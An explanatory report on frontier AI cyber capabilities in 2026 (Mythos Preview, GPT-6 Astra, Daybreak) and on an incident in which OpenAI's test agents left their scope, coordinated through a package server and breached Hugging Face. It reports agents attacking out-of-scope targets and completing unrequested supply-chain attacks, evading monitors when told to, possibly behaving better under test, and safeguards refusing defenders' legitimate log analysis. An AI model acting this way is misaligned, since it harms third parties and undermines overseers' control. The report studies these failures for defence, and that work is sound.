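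Mozilla's experience suggests that Mythos Preview also has an advantage in finding flaws. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities found while testing the model on Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6, according to The Indian Express. Without knowing how much computing power and staff time went into each search, it is hard to tell how much of that increase came from the model. Schneier overstates the opposite case in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, on Schneier on Security, when he writes that the claim that Mythos finds flaws better than other models is "just not true". The evidence fits a moderate lead in finding flaws and, at least in spring 2026, a large one in exploiting them without help.

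### Project Glasswing

Anthropic called its restricted release Project Glasswing. The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, along with several security companies. Anthropic said the release would let them repair critical software before attackers had similarly capable models. Penligent reports that Anthropic also promised up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. Anthropic had about 50 partners by late May and later extended access to 150 more organisations.

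Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May, reported that the company and its partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. One was in wolfSSL, a cryptography library used in billions of devices. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026), the model's exploit would have let an attacker forge the certificate that identifies a bank's website, but wolfSSL's developers have since patched the flaw.

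Anthropic had also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself, and it publishes the results in an occasionally updated ledger. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) tracks the ledger over time.

| | May | September | November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Findings | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Listed individually in the ledger | Not given | 2,736 | 7,349 |
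| Marked as fixed | 97 | 202 | 217 |
| Share of checked findings that were real | 90.8% | 91.4% | 94.2% |

VulnCheck calls this a "staggering failure", but most of the 37,966 findings were candidates that Anthropic hadn't yet reported to the maintainers who would fix them. It is fairer to compare the 217 fixes with the roughly 5,100 flaws that Anthropic had reported, which gives a rate of about 4%, still very low. The 217 is probably an undercount, since VulnCheck traced 442 published vulnerabilities to Anthropic, about twice as many as the ledger marks as fixed. At the end of November, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reported that Anthropic now counted 629 of 5,087 flaws as patched, or about 12%, but didn't explain the increase.

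VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 flaws, and took this as evidence against the claim that the model is dangerous. The number could equally be low because defenders patched the flaws in time, which was the purpose of the project.

### The people who have to fix the flaws

Patching is slower than finding flaws because more of it depends on people. In roughly the first nine weeks, Anthropic reported about 25 verified flaws a day and maintainers visibly fixed about one and a half a day, according to an analysis by the security company Tuskira, summarised by Help Net Security. Maintainers typically acknowledged a report within about five hours. But a fix can break other software, so companies that use the program need to test the fix before installing it. Tuskira estimates that it takes three to five months to get from a private report to a repaired system.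 Having the model write the fix doesn't necessarily help. When Cloudflare let it write patches, some repaired the original bug but broke other code.

Stenberg describes the strain on curl, a small project. By May, it was getting more than one security report a day from all sources, about twice as many as in 2025, and he was spending almost all his working time on them. Most were detailed and high-quality, so he couldn't dismiss them quickly. The project then refused all vulnerability reports throughout July to let its maintainers rest.

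Anthropic was also short of reviewers. In October it had checked only about 6,000 of 29,000 candidate flaws, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). It then launched OSS Scanner, which lets maintainers request a scan and judge the results themselves, and sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who had asked for all findings. This shifts checking to maintainers, who already had too much of it, although they can decline.

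Those reports seem to be of much lower quality. Of 34 reports to curl that were public by November, Stenberg's team had decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low-severity vulnerabilities and not yet decided on nine. Only about a quarter of the decided reports were therefore vulnerabilities, compared with the 94% that Anthropic claims for findings that people have checked. The difference suggests that much of the earlier accuracy came from human reviewers, though curl is only one of thousands of projects and an especially hard one in which to find new flaws.

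In November Anthropic announced that from January 2027 it will give maintainers 30 days instead of 90 to fix serious flaws before it publishes them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* (2026) reports Anthropic's reasoning that another model is now likely to find the same bug. The ledger offers some support for this, with 1,654 findings marked as duplicates by November, compared with two in September. The shorter deadline won't increase maintainers' capacity to fix flaws, but Anthropic promises to supply a patch or temporary remedy where it can.

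Developers can also protect software without fixing each flaw, by limiting the code that strangers can reach. TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues* describes how Anthropic used Claude to search 25 open-source projects for code that was unnecessarily exposed in this way. In response, the developers of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote machines, put about 20% of its code out of reach of users who haven't logged in. This protects against any flaws in that code, including those nobody has found.

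### Who was left out

Restricting the model also excluded people with important software to defend. Stenberg, the lead developer of a program installed on billions of devices, signed a contract for access through the Linux Foundation. He waited for weeks but never got it, and someone else eventually ran the scan for him. Less prominent maintainers probably had little chance of direct access.

A second objection is that outsiders couldn't check Anthropic's claims because they couldn't use the model. Schneier complains that the company refuses to release details and asks for trust instead. Anthropic has a reasonable excuse for withholding details of unpatched flaws, but a weaker one for withholding failure rates, which wouldn't help attackers.

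Anthropic's defence was that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough for a general release. Cloudflare's experience supports this. The version it used lacked the extra safeguards of public models. It sometimes refused legitimate research anyway, but could then agree to the same task after an unrelated change. Epoch AI relays the sceptical reply that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and its public launch caused no catastrophe. But GPT-5.5 launched with filters that stopped it from making progress on any exploit in ExploitGym, so its launch is weak evidence of what would have happened if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview without safeguards.

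### From code to a remote service

An attacker can't use much of the method behind these results against a service whose code they can't obtain. They can't rank its source files or compile the program with AddressSanitizer. Each of the thousand OpenBSD runs had a private copy, but a thousand similar runs against a company's server would appear in its logs, and the first crash might alert its staff.

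Success on source code is still a good predictor of success against the open-source parts of such a service. If a company runs an open-source server or library, an attacker can do the research offline and contact the live system only when an exploit is ready. For example, the model found the FreeBSD flaw by reading code, but the finished exploit works over a network against a machine whose files the attacker has never seen. The company's configuration may still block the attack.

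Binary analysis extends the same approach to commercial products that anyone can buy, such as Artifactory. Anthropic's results suggest that keeping source code private does little on its own to protect these products. But without a success rate, nobody can estimate how much more work it takes to find flaws in them than in open-source programs.

The prediction is weakest for code that a company wrote for itself and never distributed. Flaws in such code are often failures to check what a user is allowed to do. When Mythos Preview had the source code, it found flaws of this kind, including ways to log in without a password, by comparing what the code did with what it was meant to do. An outsider has to infer both from the server's replies. Schneier on Security adds that language models do best on material like their training data, such as widely used open-source code, which a private service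 may not resemble.

Direct comparisons in XBOW's tests and AnonVul suggest that models lose some, but far from all, of their ability without the source code. But both used known flaws in open-source applications, and they are probably weak evidence about flaws like the one in OpenBSD, where an outsider would see nothing unusual until the machine crashed.

Some flaws a model finds in source code would be useless to a remote attacker, so Cloudflare traces whether an outsider can reach them. A count of flaws found in source code therefore overstates the number of ways into a running service. Mythos Preview's record is strong evidence that it could attack the public software inside a closed service, but only weak evidence that it could find new flaws in the private code around it.

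## GPT-6 Astra and the limits placed on who may use cyber capability

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public and gave it only to chosen partners, through Project Glasswing. In September 2026, OpenAI instead released GPT-6 Astra widely but blocked its most advanced hacking abilities for everyone except vetted customers. Far more people can therefore use Astra, but only safeguards prevent ill-intentioned customers from using those abilities, and OpenAI decides who counts as a defender.

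### High and Critical

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets the company's rules for models that could cause severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It has two thresholds for cybersecurity.

A model counts as High if it removes bottlenecks that now limit how many attacks people can carry out. It could do this by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets, meaning systems set up fairly well to resist attack, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice.

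A model is Critical if, with suitable tools, it can do either of these things:

- find zero-days of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems and write working exploits for them, with no human intervention
- devise a new strategy for a whole attack on hardened targets and carry it out, given only a general goal.

A model that can find zero-days could be rated either High or Critical. *Strengthening cyber resilience*, a post OpenAI published after the framework, describes High as including models that can write working zero-day exploits for remote attacks on well-defended systems. Critical mainly adds breadth and independence. But the framework gives no numbers for "many" and no test for "hardened", so two careful people could rate a model differently based on the same results.

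Neither threshold depends on whether the model has access to source code. A model could be rated Critical even if it had read the code of every target, so the rating doesn't show whether OpenAI's claim about attacks without source code is true.

OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a High model. A Critical model also needs them during development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. A group of OpenAI's leaders recommends what is required, and top management can accept or reject the advice.

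### From February to December

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. According to the model's system card (the safety report that accompanies a release), this was a precaution. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security rules.

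OpenAI had already slowed down because of the Hugging Face intrusion, in which Astra took no part. It stopped some training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks and then continued with smaller-scale work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, cites both the intrusion and the early results on Astra as reasons for strengthening the company's safeguards. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) announced on 1 September that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release.

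A strict reader could argue that the framework required OpenAI to halt all development of Astra on 7 August. OpenAI could answer that the rule applies once a model reaches Critical, and that it confirmed Astra had done so only on 1 September, when it also judged the safeguards sufficient. The rule seems to allow both readings, which is a weakness because it was meant for this situation.

OpenAI began releasing Astra in stages on 3 September, starting with a limited set of organisations. It planned to add paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers over the following days. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests. A small group of testers could use Astra for advanced security work, and approved defenders were to get that access later.

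On 5 November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version built for security work that it also rates Critical. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that only selected customers in the most permissive tier of OpenAI's access programme got the model at first, and that the company planned to extend access to the rest of that tier within weeks. Before the release, OpenAI had again paused training of its most powerful models in late September. It resumed training in October with the models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider's Russian-language report *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber*.

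Axios reported in August that OpenAI is also rewriting the framework (*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). No new version appears to have come out by December, so the April 2025 thresholds still apply.

### What the Critical rating rests on

The strongest evidence in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) comes from tests on a widely used browser and an operating-system kernel. Human experts supervised for safety but weren't allowed to suggest ideas or steer the research. Astra could run up to 64 sub-agents. After 29 hours, it had chained several zero-days into an attack that broke out of the browser's protections and ran commands on the computer. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual defences, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. In the operating-system test, Astra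 went from an ordinary user's rights to full control within 12 hours.

Astra had the source code in both tests. It also had the code in Sandbox Bench, an internal set of 22 challenges, 21 of them built on zero-days. Astra succeeded on 10 of the 22 challenges, and GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on one.

The evidence without source code is thinner. SRE-Bench tests reverse engineering on 262 binaries compiled from 19 private programs, so they can't have been in a model's training data. With four attempts at each, Astra fully solved 99.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol 68.7%. This suggests that keeping code private will protect commercial software less and less. But the benchmark measures how well a model understands a program, which is only part of finding a flaw in it. Attackers also don't have the binary when they target a closed online service.

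Some of Astra's benchmark scores also partly reflect memorized information. In one ExploitBench task, the model couldn't exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw in the same software and used that. OpenAI therefore built a newer set of 20 flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two zero-days during the test.

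Whether this meets the definition depends on how one reads "many hardened" systems. Irregular, which tested Astra for OpenAI, gave it 226 challenges on real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, and the successes included zero-days in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI's own tests did produce successes on targets it calls hardened, so the two organisations may use the word differently. Critical looks like a reasonable rating for a company that prefers to err on the side of caution, though the published evidence doesn't require it.

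OpenAI credits GPT-6 Cyber with finding 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla rated high-severity. A research system built around the model also flagged 2,308 possible flaws in the Linux kernel, reproduced 1,724 and produced working exploits for 948, according to Playtech's Romanian report *OpenAI a creat un AI atât de periculos*. CNA reports that 588 of those 948 flaws were previously unknown. The Linux search cost $1.2 million, or roughly $1,300 per exploit, according to a TechCrunch report summarised in The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. All 948 exploits require an existing account on the machine, and both Firefox and Linux are open source.

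### Trained refusal

OpenAI's innermost safeguard is training the model to refuse dangerous requests. This works against people who simply ask, but others use jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. On OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%.

The comparison probably overstates Astra's improvement over earlier models. According to the system card, attacker models wrote the prompts in the fixed jailbreak tests to beat those earlier models, so the earlier models were bound to do badly. To check that Astra hadn't merely learned to recognise its training examples, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker model it hadn't used in training.

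At a refusal rate of 91.5%, 8.5% of these requests get through. An attacker who made ten independent attempts at that rate would have about a 59% chance of at least one success. This calculation shows why refusal alone isn't a reliable safeguard, but it doesn't estimate how often Astra's safeguards fail, because real attempts aren't independent and these tests leave out the classifiers around the model.

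Refusal is also weak against requests that look innocent. An attacker can ask for a network scanner in one conversation and for help with a crashing program in another. OpenAI's threat model includes someone who combines such permissible steps from several sessions or accounts into a harmful operation.

### Classifiers

Classifiers screen the model's inputs and outputs. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI added another kind that checks the model's internal activity for signs of abuse while the model is running. A classifier can catch a jailbreak that works on the model, because the attacker has to get past both at once. The clearest result is still from ExploitGym, where GPT-5.5 made no progress on any exploit with its normal filters on.

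Classifiers are bad at judging intent, because the same exploit code may come from someone planning an attack or someone cleaning up after one. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to interrupt legitimate work at launch, including long-running tasks and work unrelated to security. Neither *Path to Astra* nor OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which accompanied the release, gives a rate for these false alarms or for the attacks that classifiers miss. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had been facing high refusal rates from all the leading models.

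### Watching accounts and agents

Astra refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk, and monitoring of those accounts covers multiple conversations together. This monitoring helps detect an attacker who splits a job into innocent-looking pieces, but it works less well if the attacker also splits the job between accounts, or between OpenAI's model and another company's. OpenAI also searches for abuse afterward and can act against the user, but by then the user already has the answer.

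A stolen account is a harder case because the thief inherits the owner's good reputation. A trusted defender's account is also more valuable to steal than an ordinary one.

Other monitors look for harm that no user asked for. They check the reasoning and actions of any Astra agent that uses tools, and stop activity that looks unauthorised. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. OpenAI reports that Astra could sometimes evade such monitors when testers told it to try.

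OpenAI believes the safeguards customers had in July would have prevented the Hugging Face intrusion. That may well be right, but the claim is based on tests the company ran itself after the intrusion.

### The UK test with the classifiers off

AISI tested a pre-release version of Astra in a fully simulated environment with OpenAI's cyber classifiers turned off. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), Astra completed an unrequested supply-chain attack on targets outside the scope of its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

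This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's own results. The company placed honeypots, fake targets that a model could attack instead of doing its work, around the hardest ExploitGym tasks. Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, targeted the honeypots in 56% of tests when run without its normal safeguards. Astra never did, yet in AISI's test it looked more than four times worse behaved than Sol.

Skill may be part of the explanation. AISI's figure counts completed attacks, and Astra is more likely to finish an attack it starts, so GPT-5.6 Sol may have attempted attacks more than 6.3% of the time. The tests also gave the models different opportunities to exceed their bounds. OpenAI modelled its honeypots on the Hugging Face incident, and Astra could have learned to avoid that kind of situation without learning to stay within bounds generally. OpenAI came close to conceding this on 9 September, when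 it added to the system card that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

AISI's 29.2% is relevant to vetted defenders, who have some of the classifiers removed but are still monitored for unauthorised actions, and to anyone worried about a stolen copy of the model. It does not estimate what an ordinary customer's agent would do, because that customer has the classifiers on.

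OpenAI ran a similar honeypot test on GPT-6 Cyber. According to Playtech, the model left out-of-scope services alone in 99.93% of cases without extra safety instructions and in all cases with them. At 99.93%, the model would make about seven unwanted attacks in ten thousand tasks. The Insider reports that OpenAI worries the model may recognise a test and behave better as a result.

### Daybreak and trusted access

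Daybreak, OpenAI's trusted access programme, had three levels when it began in May 2026, according to C# Corner's *OpenAI Unveils “Daybreak*. In August, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) described two tiers for approved defenders. Daybreak Blue gives them the general models without the system-level cyber safeguards, for work such as reviewing code, analysing malware and responding to incidents. Daybreak Red gives them models that OpenAI has trained for security work and that refuse much less, for tasks such as developing exploits.

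OpenAI measured how often each combination carries out advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or building a chain of exploits.

| Access | Model | Requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary customer | GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.5% |
| Daybreak Blue | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.0% |
| Daybreak Red | GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| Daybreak Red | GPT-5.6-Cyber | 95.0% |

The first two rows differ only slightly. GPT-5.6 Sol still declines nearly everything in this test when Blue removes the classifiers, so the model's trained refusals account for almost all the blocking of openly offensive requests. Blue should help more with defensive work that only looks suspicious to a classifier, but this test doesn't measure that.

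The table also shows that Red mainly gives customers permission to do more. GPT-5.6-Cyber beat GPT-5.6 Sol on some tasks, including ExploitGym, but The Next Web reports that it did worse at finding and reporting vulnerabilities, which OpenAI attributes to shorter reports. GPT-5.6 Sol also led on ExploitBench under the standard limit, according to the same article. A customer who moved from Blue to Red in August therefore got a model that refused far fewer requests but was only somewhat more capable. GPT-6 Cyber may have changed this, as The Insider reports that it solved 48.5% of ExploitGym, compared with 42.4% for Astra and 32.1% for GPT-5.6-Cyber.

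Applicants for access must prove who they are and sign legal statements about what they will do. Individual members must also use a hardware security key, a physical device that makes a stolen password much less useful. Playtech reports that OpenAI also restricts which internet addresses GPT-6 Cyber customers can connect from. These measures protect well against outsiders but do less to stop an approved customer's employee from using the model on a target the customer has no right to attack. OpenAI depends on monitoring to deal with that kind of misuse.

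The Vanguard USA reports that "thousands" of security professionals take part in Daybreak. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* promises $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support for those who protect essential services. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* lists NATO, Ukraine's digital ministry and several European cyber agencies among the users. It also describes how two EU bodies reviewed 27 software projects using models from OpenAI and others. Maintainers had assessed 88 of the possible flaws and confirmed 95% of those 88.

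Poland's CERT Polska used OpenAI's models to help find six flaws in RouterOS, the proprietary software on MikroTik's routers, and MikroTik has released fixes. Few successes on closed-source products have been published, and in this one people directed the work and tested the findings on real systems.

OpenAI's defensive tools mostly start from an application's source code. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s Daybreak brings AI agents to security testing and vulnerability fixes* (2026) describes two tools that OpenAI introduced in November. Red Team examines the code, confirms attack paths and checks whether a patch blocks them. Defense Factory traces a flaw through the code and drafts a fix for engineers to review. A company that owns its code can therefore give its defenders access that an outside attacker doesn't have, which is perhaps the best argument that these models will favour defence.

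### When the models refused the defenders

These safeguards can also block defenders. When Hugging Face began investigating the intrusion in July, its staff sent the attackers' logs to leading commercial models for analysis. The logs were full of real attack commands and exploit code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. Hugging Face then turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. It hasn't named the providers that blocked its requests.

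The company also noticed that, with its own model, it didn't have to send the stolen credentials in the logs to anyone. Its staff didn't yet know that OpenAI's agents had attacked them. If they had succeeded in using one of OpenAI's models, they would have been sending the evidence to OpenAI.

Hugging Face advised defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it. It added that this was "not an argument against safety measures" on commercial models, but pointed out that the victim had to obey a usage policy and the attacker did not.

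### Who should hold the keys

The case for gated access is that a developer keeps control over its model, which it would lose by publishing the weights. Even a temporary restriction gives defenders time to find and fix flaws before attackers have comparable tools. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a policy paper from October, calls this brief period the "defender's window".

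Supporters of open access reply that the restrictions mostly stop people who follow the rules. Criminals can already use open-weight models, which AISI estimated in July to be only four to seven months behind. Some security researchers complain, according to The Vanguard USA, that even Daybreak Blue leaves them at a disadvantage against attackers who use these models. A lead of a few months is also short, because many maintainers take longer than that to fix vulnerabilities they already know about.

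The other objection is that users depend on a provider, and a government can also cut off their access. Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) mentions that the US Commerce Department used export controls to temporarily block access to new Anthropic models in June. A hospital or a foreign bank that had built its defences around such a model could have lost it overnight, whereas a downloaded model would have kept working.

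OpenAI responded to the Hugging Face case by adding the company to its trusted access programme. That should help in the next incident, and Blue explicitly covers incident response. The programme doesn't help an organisation that discovers during an attack that it should have applied, and most victims are less prominent than Hugging Face. It also doesn't address an organisation's wish to keep stolen credentials in-house.

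Much of this disagreement can be resolved by considering what a defender needs the model for. Reading logs doesn't require a model that can break into a hardened browser, and GLM-5.2 managed it despite being months behind the best closed models. The incident is therefore a good argument for making capable open-weight models available, and for classifiers that can tell a victim's logs from an attacker's plans, but a poor one for publishing the weights of a model like Astra. However, a model that is a few months ahead could be decisive in finding a zero-day before an attacker does, and researchers doing this work have the most reason to resent having to ask for access.

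### Proposals in Congress

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down those systems. After consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order developers to use that ability on a system that can cause catastrophic harm. Washington Examiner's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model* adds that the government could require companies to report incidents and that penalties could reach $20 million per violation.

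In a later statement from his office, Rep. Ted Lieu says the bill wouldn't stifle innovation and compares it to crash testing for cars. He wants Congress to pass it this year. His office's releases confirm only that it has been introduced, and it will lapse if it hasn't become law when this Congress ends in early January 2027.

The bill might have done little to stop the July attack. OpenAI could presumably have stopped its agents at any time, but it recognised what they had done only after the attack was over. The duty to report incidents might therefore be more useful than the shutdown requirement. A strict version of that requirement might also amount to a ban on publishing the most powerful open-weight models, because a developer probably couldn't shut down a model that thousands of people had downloaded.

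Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, have introduced a bill that takes a slower approach. It would require large developers to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. An auditor could check, for instance, whether a company's classifiers work as well as it claims, which outsiders can't easily do now.

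A proposal reported by Cybersecurity Dive would require AI companies to give developers of critical open-source software access to advanced models that can find and fix vulnerabilities. Someone like Stenberg, who never got access to Mythos Preview, would then have a legal claim to a model rather than having to wait for a company to grant access. The proposal would also fund grants for these developers and give CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, $300 million over three years.

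## Detecting and resisting attacks run by AI agents

An AI developer's safeguards protect a company only from attackers who use the developer's models through the developer's own service. The company has to notice and stop all other attacks itself. In summer 2026 both Hugging Face and OpenAI had alerts that pointed to the agents' activity, but staff either didn't see them soon enough or didn't recognise what they meant.

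### How Hugging Face noticed the intrusion

Hugging Face uses a language model to sort its security telemetry, which records logins, network connections and the programs that machines start. Most odd events in these records are harmless. Hugging Face credits the discovery to its system connecting several signals that looked unimportant separately.

Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote an industry post-mortem of the incident, writes for SANS that the agents' individual probes fell below the level that staff would normally investigate. Combining such signals can reduce false alarms. Suppose a company has 1,000 machines, and each of four odd events happens innocently on 1% of them every day. Investigating every instance of one event would produce ten false alarms a day. Investigating only when all four occur on the same machine on the same day would produce about one false alarm every 100,000 days if the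 events were independent. Real events aren't independent, since one software update can cause several of them at once, so the true improvement is smaller.

Combining signals is also harder in practice because they appear in different logs. One log may show that a worker read a credential, while only the cloud provider's log shows somebody using it an hour later. In the Hugging Face breach, thousands of failed attempts hid the successful one. *Deception and the OpenAI / Hugging Face agentic breach* (Cox, 2026) quotes Hugging Face as saying that it had to correlate "thousands of low-signal events across several systems" while the agents kept trying new paths.

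Hugging Face's team later briefed several hundred security leaders. Evron, who hosted the briefing, published his notes as *Lessons Learned from the Hugging Face Security Team*. He writes that traditional detection systems expect one or two attack paths at a time, and that customers' legitimate use of agents on the platform resembles an attack. More companies will presumably face this second problem as their own staff start using agents.

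Hugging Face's system found the compromise but didn't rate the alert as serious enough to wake the on-call team. According to the passage Cox quotes, the team lost "precious time" as a result. The agents got in early on Saturday 11 July, and according to Hugging Face's disclosure, the system detected them the following week. Correlation therefore found the attack only after the agents had been inside for much of a weekend.

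### Reconstructing what the agents did

Hugging Face then ran analysis agents over more than 17,000 recorded events. The agents built a timeline, listed the credentials the intruder had touched and separated real damage from distractions. The company says this took hours instead of the usual days. Vectra AI, which sells detection software, puts the time at about one hour, and according to Evron's notes, the response would have taken weeks without coding agents. All three sources describe a large time saving, but its size is uncertain because nobody repeated the work by hand.

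The evidence was also confusing because the agents had left behind invented output and pieces of benchmark code. According to SANS, responders couldn't distinguish some of this code from rootkits, programs that hide an intruder's presence, so they rebuilt roughly a third of the company's infrastructure from clean copies. Rebuilding is expensive, but it works even if nobody is sure what the attacker did to a machine.

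skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* quotes the company as saying that it recovered the agent's actions from the agent's own logs on a code sandbox. Hugging Face was fortunate to have such detailed evidence, because a careful attacker would have deleted those logs. Elastic lists other careless habits that can help defenders recognise an agent, such as repeating actions that have already succeeded or following a skilful attack with a malformed command. It advises using these habits only as supporting evidence, which seems wise because a criminal could build a harness that suppresses them.

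Attackers and defenders also have to pay for computing. Evron recommends that companies reserve money for running models during an incident. In his notes, he estimates the attackers' cost at $100,000 but doesn't explain the estimate.

### The alerts OpenAI investigated

On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to a port sweep inside its research environment. In a port sweep, a program checks many machines for services it can connect to. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using Artifactory, the package server, to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

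The next alert came on 5 July, after the agents' heavy use had made Artifactory unavailable. This time responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and reported the flaw to JFrog. OpenAI resumed cyber tests on 7 July, and agents had internet access again the next day.

OpenAI had noticed and investigated the activity twice before the agents reached Hugging Face. It admitted in its August report that the leaders responsible for detection and response didn't realise how significant the communication between agents was. The significance was probably harder to recognise because the alerts came from a hacking test, where staff expect scans and attempted break-ins.

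When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, OpenAI still didn't connect it with its own agents. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, a third alert led OpenAI to investigate agents attacking its own systems. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its investigators had also found the outside account and the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server. The two companies could establish that they had been investigating the same attack only by comparing their records.

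OpenAI claims that its current monitoring, in which models read agents' reasoning and actions, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That may be true, but OpenAI improved the monitoring after studying this incident, so it knew what to look for. An earlier alert helps only if someone acts on it, and staff had already let one run continue after an alert.

The most useful change may therefore be to the rules for responding. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitors find something worrying. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. In June, by contrast, responders apparently needed a reason to stop the run. OpenAI is also building a way to end tests automatically if nobody responds to an alert.

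The rest of OpenAI's plan aims to limit what a compromised test can reach. Risky code has to run in virtual machines behind two separate layers of network isolation. The company is also adding decoys and developing agents that regularly attack its own research systems to check that the controls work.

### Where defences could interrupt an attack

Elastic matched each stage of the Hugging Face intrusion with detection rules that its customers can already use, and recommended ways to prevent similar attacks. The table is a simplified version of Elastic's analysis.

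| Stage | Signs the rules look for | Measures that could interrupt it |
|---|---|---|
| Running code on a worker | The worker starts a command line or a program that downloads files | Treat datasets as untrusted code; turn off template evaluation where possible |
| Collecting credentials | A program searches files or settings for secrets | Keep long-lived credentials off workers |
| Gaining control of a machine | Someone creates a pod with unusually broad rights | Refuse such pods by default |
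| Moving to other systems | A credential appears at a new address or reads many secrets | Use short-lived credentials for each cluster; divide the network into segments |
| Communicating with the attacker | A worker contacts an unusual destination, often after encoding data | Limit outbound connections |

Elastic based this mapping on public accounts and replayed the attack using mock data. It doesn't claim to cover everything the agents tried, and it didn't test its rules against the agents. Elastic also sells the product that contains the rules. The mapping is still useful because it shows how much of the attack produced signs that existing tools can look for.

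Elastic's main advice is to watch for outcomes, such as a program reading credentials, even when the program is approved. A coding assistant may install packages all day, so staff might be tempted to exempt it from alerts altogether. An attacker who took control of the assistant would then be able to act through it without triggering any.

The order of events in July suggests that detection rules alone would have caught the attack late. The file disclosure exposed the worker's credentials without starting a new program, so a rule that flags unexpected programs would probably not have triggered for another eleven and a half hours. Keeping valuable credentials off the worker would have helped from the start.

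Short-lived credentials would have helped less at first. The agents were sharing the worker's credentials 26 minutes after the file disclosure, so a one-hour credential would still have worked. It would have expired before they ran their first command on the worker, but they could have repeated the disclosure to get a new one. Short-lived credentials make an attacker exploit the same flaw repeatedly, which gives defenders more chances to notice. They would also have made it less likely that the 14 user tokens the agents found in a public dataset still worked.

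How much access each credential gave mattered more. One stolen credential let an agent list about 54 Kubernetes destinations. If Hugging Face had used a separate credential for each cluster, as Elastic recommends, the agents would have had to steal several to learn as much. Segmentation, which prevents machines in one part of a network from connecting to those in another, would have confined the agents to fewer systems.

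Limits on outbound traffic are harder to set correctly because attackers can pass instructions through services that a machine needs to contact. SANS Internet Storm Center warns that blocking ordinary internet access doesn't block every outbound route.

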